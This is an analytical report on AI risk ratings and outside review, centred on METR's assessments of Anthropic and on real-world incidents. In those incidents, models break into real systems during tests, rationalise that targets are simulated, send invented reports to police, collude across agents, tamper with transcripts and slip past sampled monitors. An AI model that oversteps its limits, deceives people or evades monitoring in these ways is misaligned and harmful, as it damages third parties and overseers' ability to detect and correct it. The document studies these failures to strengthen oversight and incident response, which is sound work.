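| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: very low | Unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review, sample test data, written answers, interviews | Yes, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues |
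| May 2026 | Automated research, February report: very low | The report and further non-public material | Yes, but not on the strength of the report's evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August report: low | The internal version of the report | Yes, by Mowshowitz's account, with doubts about the method |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report: low | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Yes, but it thought the models might have crossed a threshold |

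In 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the model was unreliable and mostly agreed with the other two claims. It mainly disputed that a scheming model would have to plan in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR thought that training could teach a model to pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing about it. For the same reason, the model might recognise a test without saying so. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, since both might be easy if the company took no precautions.

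METR still accepted the rating, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. That was a good reason in 2025, but it can't support a rating of Mythos 5 or Model 2. METR's objections therefore matter more now than they did then.

The review also changed the report. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication.

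But METR had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for the models. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. A company trying to deceive METR could probably have succeeded. Even the reviewers used the labels inconsistently, calling the risk "low" in their summary and "very low" in their conclusions.

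In May 2026, METR accepted the "very low" rating because of outside evidence, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. A template with one line for "reviewed by METR" would not show this, so the entry should record both whether the reviewer accepted the rating and whether it accepted the developer's evidence.

The review of 20 October was lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

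A veto weakens a review even if the company never uses it, because the public can't tell whether all the reviews were favourable or the unfavourable ones were blocked. Anthropic had also reviewed METR's 2025 text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, although METR understood informally that this was to prevent leaks and not to approve its conclusions. There is no sign that Anthropic suppressed anything in either case, but readers could be surer of that if it had never had the power to do so.

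### Agreeing with the word, disputing the threshold

METR had much more access for the work it published on 5 November, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public August report "overall understates" how much research was speeding up.

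METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold requires a doubling, which is well inside that interval, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate also includes models trained after July, and METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who didn't take part in the investigation. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

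METR could agree with the rating and doubt the threshold because Anthropic doesn't define "low" as a probability. A developer that puts the risk at 1 in 900 a year and a reviewer that puts it at 1 in 60 could both call it "low", although the reviewer's estimate is 15 times higher. METR and Anthropic's disagreement emerged once there was a number to assess. Because "low" can cover such different estimates, METR's run of agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks.

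Outsiders can't easily check METR's side of the argument either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had made small redactions to its own report, which METR considered justified.

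Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

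The safety argument for redaction is serious, but a company about to sell shares to the public would want the redactions anyway. Anthropic could let a second evaluator see the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. That would provide a check on METR's judgment without revealing methods to competitors.

### Access and independence

On 15 October, three weeks before those reports, Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as promising that it cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. McCandlish described METR's November work as separate from this arrangement. The rules for that work let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

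CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (SecureBio) | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the middle tier |

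Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

This is a large change from earlier practice. In March, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the company's main claims. The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and a redacted version went only to some METR staff (METR, 2026).

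SecureBio's place in the lowest tier is a concern because it is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which includes the rating that Anthropic got wrong in February because of the missing filters. Keeping details about weapons out of public documents is reasonable, but narrow redactions would be enough. Anthropic has agreed to consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

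Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which is one of the concerns experts raised with Reuters. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its negotiations went on.

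Money is less of a problem for METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research, and a company could withdraw both from a reviewer it disliked.

### A report writer's criticism

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI draws on his experience writing its safety documents. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he was also the lead writer of the Astra system card. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay explaining why.

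Robinson argues that rules and laws won't be enough without a change of culture. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague in his three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to hire such people and work the way nuclear plants do, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, because he believes nobody yet knows how to make sure a model behaves well when no one is watching.

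The replies that Mowshowitz collected came from individuals. Joshua Achiam called the point about safety engineering "substantial and correct", and thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz labels him as OpenAI, but Gizmodo reported that he had already resigned, so his reply was not a concession by the company. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, also agreed with Robinson and regretted helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models early and learning from their use. An OpenAI employee known as roon answered Brundage that the practice had been a massive success, and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned this through iterative deployment. Mowshowitz thinks Robinson is right but asks for too little, since the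 culture Robinson describes would have suited the models of six months earlier.

Robinson criticises how OpenAI works, not any particular rating. The Astra card also counts in OpenAI's favour because it includes much that is unflattering, such as the company's doubt that it could detect a model deliberately hiding its abilities. Still, if he is right, a careless organisation can produce a careful document. A developer could fill in all ten lines of the template truthfully and still have safeguards that fail because nobody planned for an ordinary mistake. A rating should therefore name the people who test the safeguards as well as those who approve the rating, and an outside reviewer should be able to speak to them in private. In October, METR asked developers to allow such interviews, publish promptly and be open about redactions.

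### Who should do the rating

A developer knows its models best because it has the training records, the staff and the unreleased versions. It can also update a rating overnight, as OpenAI did for Astra, but it loses money when the rating is strict. An outsider has less to lose from a strict rating, but has less information, starts later and depends on the developer for access.

Some outsiders avoid that dependence by working mainly from what companies publish or volunteer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to give whole companies letter grades. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, no company scored above C+. Like SaferAI's percentages for safety frameworks, these grades are useful for comparing companies and putting pressure on the worst of them. But a hospital can't use a company's C+ to judge whether a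 particular model is safe to use, and the grade isn't on the same scale as a rating of "low". The institute also has a position on how fast AI should advance, which readers should bear in mind as they would a developer's commercial interest.

For individual ratings, it is probably best if the developer rates first and an outsider with full access then fills in the same template before seeing the developer's answer. METR's reviews mostly began with Anthropic's argument and looked for faults in it, which makes it easy to miss a danger that Anthropic never thought of, such as the contractors' platforms. Comparing the two forms would also show how much the two sides differed in their confidence and in what would change their minds, even when both had written "low" at the top.

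## Finding out what an incident shows

A risk rating usually depends on several claims. A developer may argue that its model can't do a harmful thing, that the model is unlikely to try, or that a safeguard would stop it. After an incident, the developer first has to decide which of these claims the incident contradicts. It can then work out which rating to reopen and which of its other models might have the same problem.

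The amount of damage an incident causes is a poor guide to whether a risk rating still holds. Suppose a developer rates the risk of sabotage "low" because its monitors catch most bad behaviour. If a fraudster tricks the model into writing a scam email that costs someone their savings, the argument about sabotage still holds. But if an agent deletes some unimportant files on the developer's own computers and nobody notices for a month, the developer has lost its main reason for the rating.

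### Four possible findings

| Finding | How to check it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability the tests missed | Repeat the task under controlled conditions and compare the result with earlier tests | Tighten the capability rating, and retest models of similar strength |
| The model has a tendency the tests missed | Replay the incident many times, changing what the model knows | Tighten the misalignment rating, add the situation to the tests, and check models with similar training |
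| A safeguard did not work | Run the safeguard on the record of the incident | Tighten every risk rating that relies on the safeguard, but leave the capability rating alone |
| Only the test set-up was at fault | Show that the model had no missed ability or tendency and that the safeguards did their job | Repair the set-up and discard the results it spoiled, but leave the ratings alone |

An incident can support more than one of these findings. A finding that only the set-up was at fault is the least damaging to the developer, but it is the hardest to establish. An engineer can find an open internet connection in an afternoon, but to show that nothing else went wrong, the developer also has to show that a well-behaved model would have done the same thing. If a test accidentally contains a real person's password and the model uses it with no way of knowing it is real, the set-up is to blame.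 If the model works out that the password is real and uses it anyway, the developer has learned something about the model that will still be true after the test is repaired.

### Searching for incidents

Anthropic searched its test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began two days later and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found all three incidents it disclosed that month.

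In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find the incidents.

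Anthropic widened the search after finding a fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs | 3 incidents, in 6 runs |
| August | Transcripts that the July search had missed | 1 more incident, from January |
| Wider search, published 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely | The same 4, and nothing else as severe |
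| Later search, published 9 October | Also tests and internal work where the model was allowed internet access | Several minor cases |

The wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude. It found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But by the same arithmetic as for clean trials, finding four out of four only supports a detection rate of at least 47%. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. A better test would be to hide 60 invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search found them all, the developer could claim that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those.

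The coverage of a search matters as much as how well it works. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes the October cases, which were found because Anthropic had extended its review to models that were supposed to be online. In one, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's website to run a calculation on its server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented witness report about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minor, but cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

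### Two in 100,000

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. One of those incidents spanned four separate runs, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation, so six runs went wrong, or about 4 per 100,000.

Neither figure is an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, partly because the rate depends on which transcripts the developer counts. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than 1 in 100 million. That is more than 2,500 times lower than the July figure, even though Anthropic had found an extra incident and its models hadn't become safer in the meantime. Most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which the model had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

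It would be more useful to know how often a model does harm when it can't solve its task and has a way out. When Anthropic simulated a situation like this, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, about 19,000 times the rate of bad runs in the July search. The 82% isn't the rate in ordinary use either, because Anthropic had an AI auditor try to provoke bad behaviour and doesn't know how often such situations arise.

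The runs were also not independent. All seven runs behind the four incidents came from one partner's tests, which had the same kind of fault, so a company may see no more incidents if it fixes the fault, or hundreds if it makes a new mistake. None of the break-ins came close to a catastrophe. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from the rate of break-ins would require knowing how often a break-in leads to much worse harm, and that can't be determined from four incidents in which it didn't. The July figure is more useful for planning. If Anthropic had run another 141,000 such tests without changing anything, it could have expected a handful of bad runs.

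### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real companies as part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign about newer models.

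On 10 August, 22 members of Congress challenged this in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic's evidence seemed to consist of what the models had written, although the company's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other way, such as by re-running the incidents with details changed.

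Anthropic answered on 24 August. Casar (2026) replied that the answer was insufficient, partly because it mentioned follow-up experiments but included very little about their results. Anthropic did report that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Casar wrote that this was exactly the possibility Anthropic had been asked to rule out in the first letter.

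On 9 September Anthropic published the experiments and withdrew its July explanation. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now attributed the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

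The best evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but the model had clearly acknowledged this at the time for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When the model was given extra evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, with or without the extra evidence. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have made a bigger difference.

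The internal model's good behaviour was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The fault in the set-up therefore explains more of what Opus 4.7 did than of what Mythos 5 did, so a developer should assess each model separately.

Some accounts still emphasize security. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Industry critics cited in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) blame security lapses at the companies for many of this year's incidents. Anthropic agrees that its own would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

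They are right about how to prevent a repeat, but a misalignment rating also has to cover what a model is likely to do when another barrier fails. The open connection can't explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulation, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. One weakness of the simulation is that a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct, but that applied to every model Anthropic tested, so it doesn't account for the gap.

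A separate incident makes it harder still to blame the set-up alone. In July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic published reviews on 23 October, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the incident from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

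The institute also found that Mythos 5 often continued after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In September, Anthropic had found that one unambiguous statement that the internet was real always stopped the model from publishing its package by the original route. That result now seems specific to that incident, so such a statement can't be relied on to stop the model in other situations.

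### What Anthropic's tests and monitors missed

Anthropic found little evidence that the models had an ability it had missed. The models broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to tighten a capability rating.

The safeguards did less well. Anthropic ran them on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three, which helps ordinary customers but not tests that run without them. A monitor that reviews internal work afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

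This monitor was among the safeguards described in the August Risk Report. A month later, Anthropic knew the monitor would probably have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. That weakens the argument for the August rating, though Anthropic has since built monitors that block such behaviour as it happens and found that they reliably catch these cases.

Anthropic also had a warning sign before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now considers removing the exercises a mistake.

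It would be unfair to expect a company to abandon a model over such a small difference. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, so its tests could not have shown how much the training exercises mattered in that situation. A developer that removes training meant to prevent a behaviour should test for that behaviour directly before relying on a reassuring overall score.

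### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use, also took part. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards for the test.

The attack revealed more about what models can do than Anthropic's break-ins did. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The agents had found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents did things together that none could have done alone. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages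 and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. A test that runs one agent at a time can't measure what agents can do together, so a capability rating based only on such tests may be too low.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ in emphasis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

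The difference affects the remedy. A developer that thought its agents were stealing answers might hide the answers better, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows more clearly why hiding the answers would not be enough.

Both accounts connect the behaviour to impossible tasks. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Anthropic's break-ins also happened when models got stuck. A developer that tests behaviour only on solvable tasks will therefore probably underestimate how likely its models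 are to behave this way.

OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had rewarded attempts to probe systems outside the task, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. Any other model that came out of that run needs checking too, even if it was not involved in the attack.

OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts, but the company did not act on them early enough. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI paused the tests after its agents caused an outage in early July, but resumed them on 7 July, four days before the attack began. It did not link its agents to the attack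 until 20 July, more than three weeks after the June alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI did monitor its agents, but a rater who had given it credit for that would have overestimated how much protection the monitoring gave. The same would apply to any rating that counts alerts as a safeguard without checking who reads them and whether that person can stop a test.

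In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had also tampered with the evidence by making it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small. Still, an investigator who relies only on transcripts may be reading an altered record, so developers need separate logs that the agents can't access.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They didn't examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the investigation is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes. They also acknowledged that, in drafting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. One commenter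 on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

### Whether the incident changed a rating

Anthropic tightened its misalignment rating in August, citing recent incidents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed any published rating of the models that attacked Hugging Face. The internal model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it seems to have had no published rating. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* reports that OpenAI said Astra was not involved, so Astra's Critical rating is a separate matter.

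One reason may be that OpenAI has no suitable rating to change. Its framework rates what a model can do, not how likely it is to misbehave, and much of what the incident revealed concerns behaviour and monitoring. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, more monitoring and delays to training, which may be more useful than a new rating. But someone who looked up Sol's cybersecurity level would not learn that it had taken part in a real attack.

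| Finding | Anthropic's break-ins | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ability | Little sign of one | Yes, especially when agents worked together |
| Missed tendency | Yes, most clearly in Mythos 5 | Yes, including cheating, persistence and adopting other agents' goals |
| Failed safeguard | Yes, nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran | Yes, the isolation failed and staff did not act on early alerts |
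| Faulty set-up | Yes, an open internet connection | Yes, tasks that may have been impossible |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* considers it a bigger test whether the next version of OpenAI's framework makes its emergency safeguards permanent. The company could use the same revision to add a rating for misalignment, so that the next incident of this kind has somewhere to appear.

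### When a developer has to update or report

The EU's Code of Practice asks a developer to update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The examples in the code include:

- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools
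- a material change in how people use it
- evidence that the original tests were less valid than the developer thought
- any condition that the developer itself had said would undermine its case.

The mention of near misses is valuable. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent tried to get forbidden internet access and failed. Nobody outside the company was harmed, but the attempt was a warning about both the model's behaviour and the barrier. The words "a similar one" also mean that a developer can't treat an incident as a problem with only one model.

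Reporting an incident to the authorities is a separate duty with fixed deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. New York's deadline applies from 2027.

| Rule and type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
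| EU code, death | 10 days |
| EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's Senate Bill 53, critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the code, the developer then has to send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, also has developers use incident reports to identify new risks.

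A short reporting deadline doesn't help if an incident falls outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. Anthropic's break-ins injured nobody, so the company probably didn't have to report them under that law.

It can also be unclear when the time limit starts. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand its significance in early July. If the time limit starts only when senior staff understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time. It would be better to count from the day anyone at the company first recognised the behaviour.

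Developers will often have to file a first report before they know the cause. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later, but did not finish the experiments that changed its explanation until September. It was right to publish quickly, but wrong to include a conclusion about the cause that it had not yet tested.

### A checklist for the first days

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one can establish the basic facts sooner. In the first days, a developer should:

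1. Stop the runs involved and any others with the same set-up. Don't restart them just because someone has repaired the first fault.
2. Save the transcripts, the network logs and the exact version of the model where no agent can alter them. Replays will need all three.
3. Warn the people affected, and work out each reporting deadline from the earliest date anyone at the company knew.
4. Record which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. Note whether they deceived anyone or worked together.
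5. Go through the argument for each published rating and mark every claim that the incident contradicts. Include ratings of similar models and ratings that rely on the same safeguard.
6. Search for other cases, including in runs where nothing seemed wrong. Hide some invented incidents among the records to measure how many the search misses.
7. Replay the incident from several points, changing one detail at a time, and repeat it with other models.
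8. Run each safeguard on the record, with and without the model's written reasoning.
9. Publish what happened, and list each of the four findings as confirmed, ruled out or still open. Don't blame the set-up alone while any of the others is open.
10. Mark the affected ratings as under review, and give a date for the decision.

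## Lowering a safety rating after an incident

Once a developer knows which of its claims an incident contradicts, it may have to lower a safety rating, which means raising the risk rating from, say, "very low" to "low". It has four choices to make, in this order:

1. mark the rating as under review at once, or wait for findings
2. move the rating by one level, or recalculate it from the argument behind it
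3. change one model's rating, or the ratings of every model that shares the fault
4. correct past ratings, or only the next one.

### Marking a rating as under review

A developer has a good reason to wait before recalculating a rating, because first explanations of an incident are often wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic blamed its break-ins mainly on a faulty test set-up, but it withdrew that explanation in September. If it had recalculated its rating in July, it would have relied on that mistaken explanation.

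However, people keep using a rating while the developer investigates. On 24 July, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5, which rated the model's alignment risk "very low". The company found the three break-ins in its records the same day. The people who wrote the card may not have known about the search, which had started only the day before, but anyone who read the card that day saw a rating that was already in doubt.

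A developer can avoid both problems by marking the rating as under review. This doesn't state a new level, so later findings can't contradict it. The developer should name the incident in the notice and give a date for the decision, because a review with no deadline could go on indefinitely. Until it decides, the developer should act as though the rating were one level stricter. If the date passes without a finding, it should publish the stricter level as the rating.

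Anthropic tightened its misalignment rating on 14 August, three weeks after it found the incidents and almost four weeks before it published the experiments that explained them. That was reasonably quick, but the company chose the new level before it understood the cause.

### Moving one level or recalculating

A developer can lower a rating by one level on the day of an incident, but the size of that change depends on how the developer divided its scale into levels, not on what went wrong. Alternatively, the developer can revise the parts of the argument behind the rating that the incident contradicted, then recalculate the rating.

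In this invented example, a developer estimates risk by multiplying three figures: the chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, the harm if it does (as a fraction of a full catastrophe), and the share of that harm its monitoring doesn't catch. It calls a risk below 5 in 10,000 "very low" and one from 5 to 50 in 10,000 "low".

| What the developer believes | Chance of the tendency | Harm if present | Share not caught | Risk |
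|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Monitoring misses more than it thought | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 in 10,000 |
| The tendency is also three times as likely | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 24 in 10,000 |
| The model could also do five times as much harm | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 120 in 10,000 |

If the incident shows only that monitoring is weaker, the risk quadruples and the rating goes from "very low" to "low", the same result as moving by one level. In the last row, the risk is above "low", so a developer that always moved by one level would understate it.

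The developer can also use the calculation to work out in advance what would change the rating. If the other two figures stay as they were before the incident, the risk reaches 5 in 10,000 when monitoring misses a quarter of the harm. The developer could publish that miss rate and test its monitoring against it.

The share of harmful actions that monitoring misses is hard to estimate because monitoring has several stages. Suppose a monitor examines a quarter of a model's actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones among them, and a second filter, meant to remove false alarms, wrongly discards half of those flags. The system catches only 10% of harmful actions. If the model has to take 20 such actions to do serious damage, the chance that the system misses all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

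That 12% is right only if the monitor is equally likely to catch each action. If all 20 happen in work it doesn't cover, it will catch none of them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's main monitor sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal work in which models used tools, and the break-ins happened in the work sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a model would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of examining one.

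Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's second filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. Some work had no monitoring at all. One employee's agents ran unmonitored on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A developer that uses a single figure such as 0.1 in its calculation should therefore check whether that figure holds where its models could do the most harm.

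### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, "very low but not negligible". The August Risk Report, which covered Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2, supported its misalignment rating with eight claims, which Mowshowitz went through one by one.

| | Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving signs | Probably true for now, but it will become less true |
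| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophes count |
| 3 | Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed | Agrees, though not with every argument for it |
| 4 | The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this | Probably true, but the arguments are weak |
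| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Sceptical, especially about a model that copies itself outside the company |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from the kind in claim 3 | Disagrees, since Anthropic would not know that the problem existed |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen | Disagrees |
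| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low | His guess too, but not obvious |

Anthropic accepts that if the first claim failed, many of the later ones would too. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, Anthropic's failure to see any would be poor evidence that there was none.

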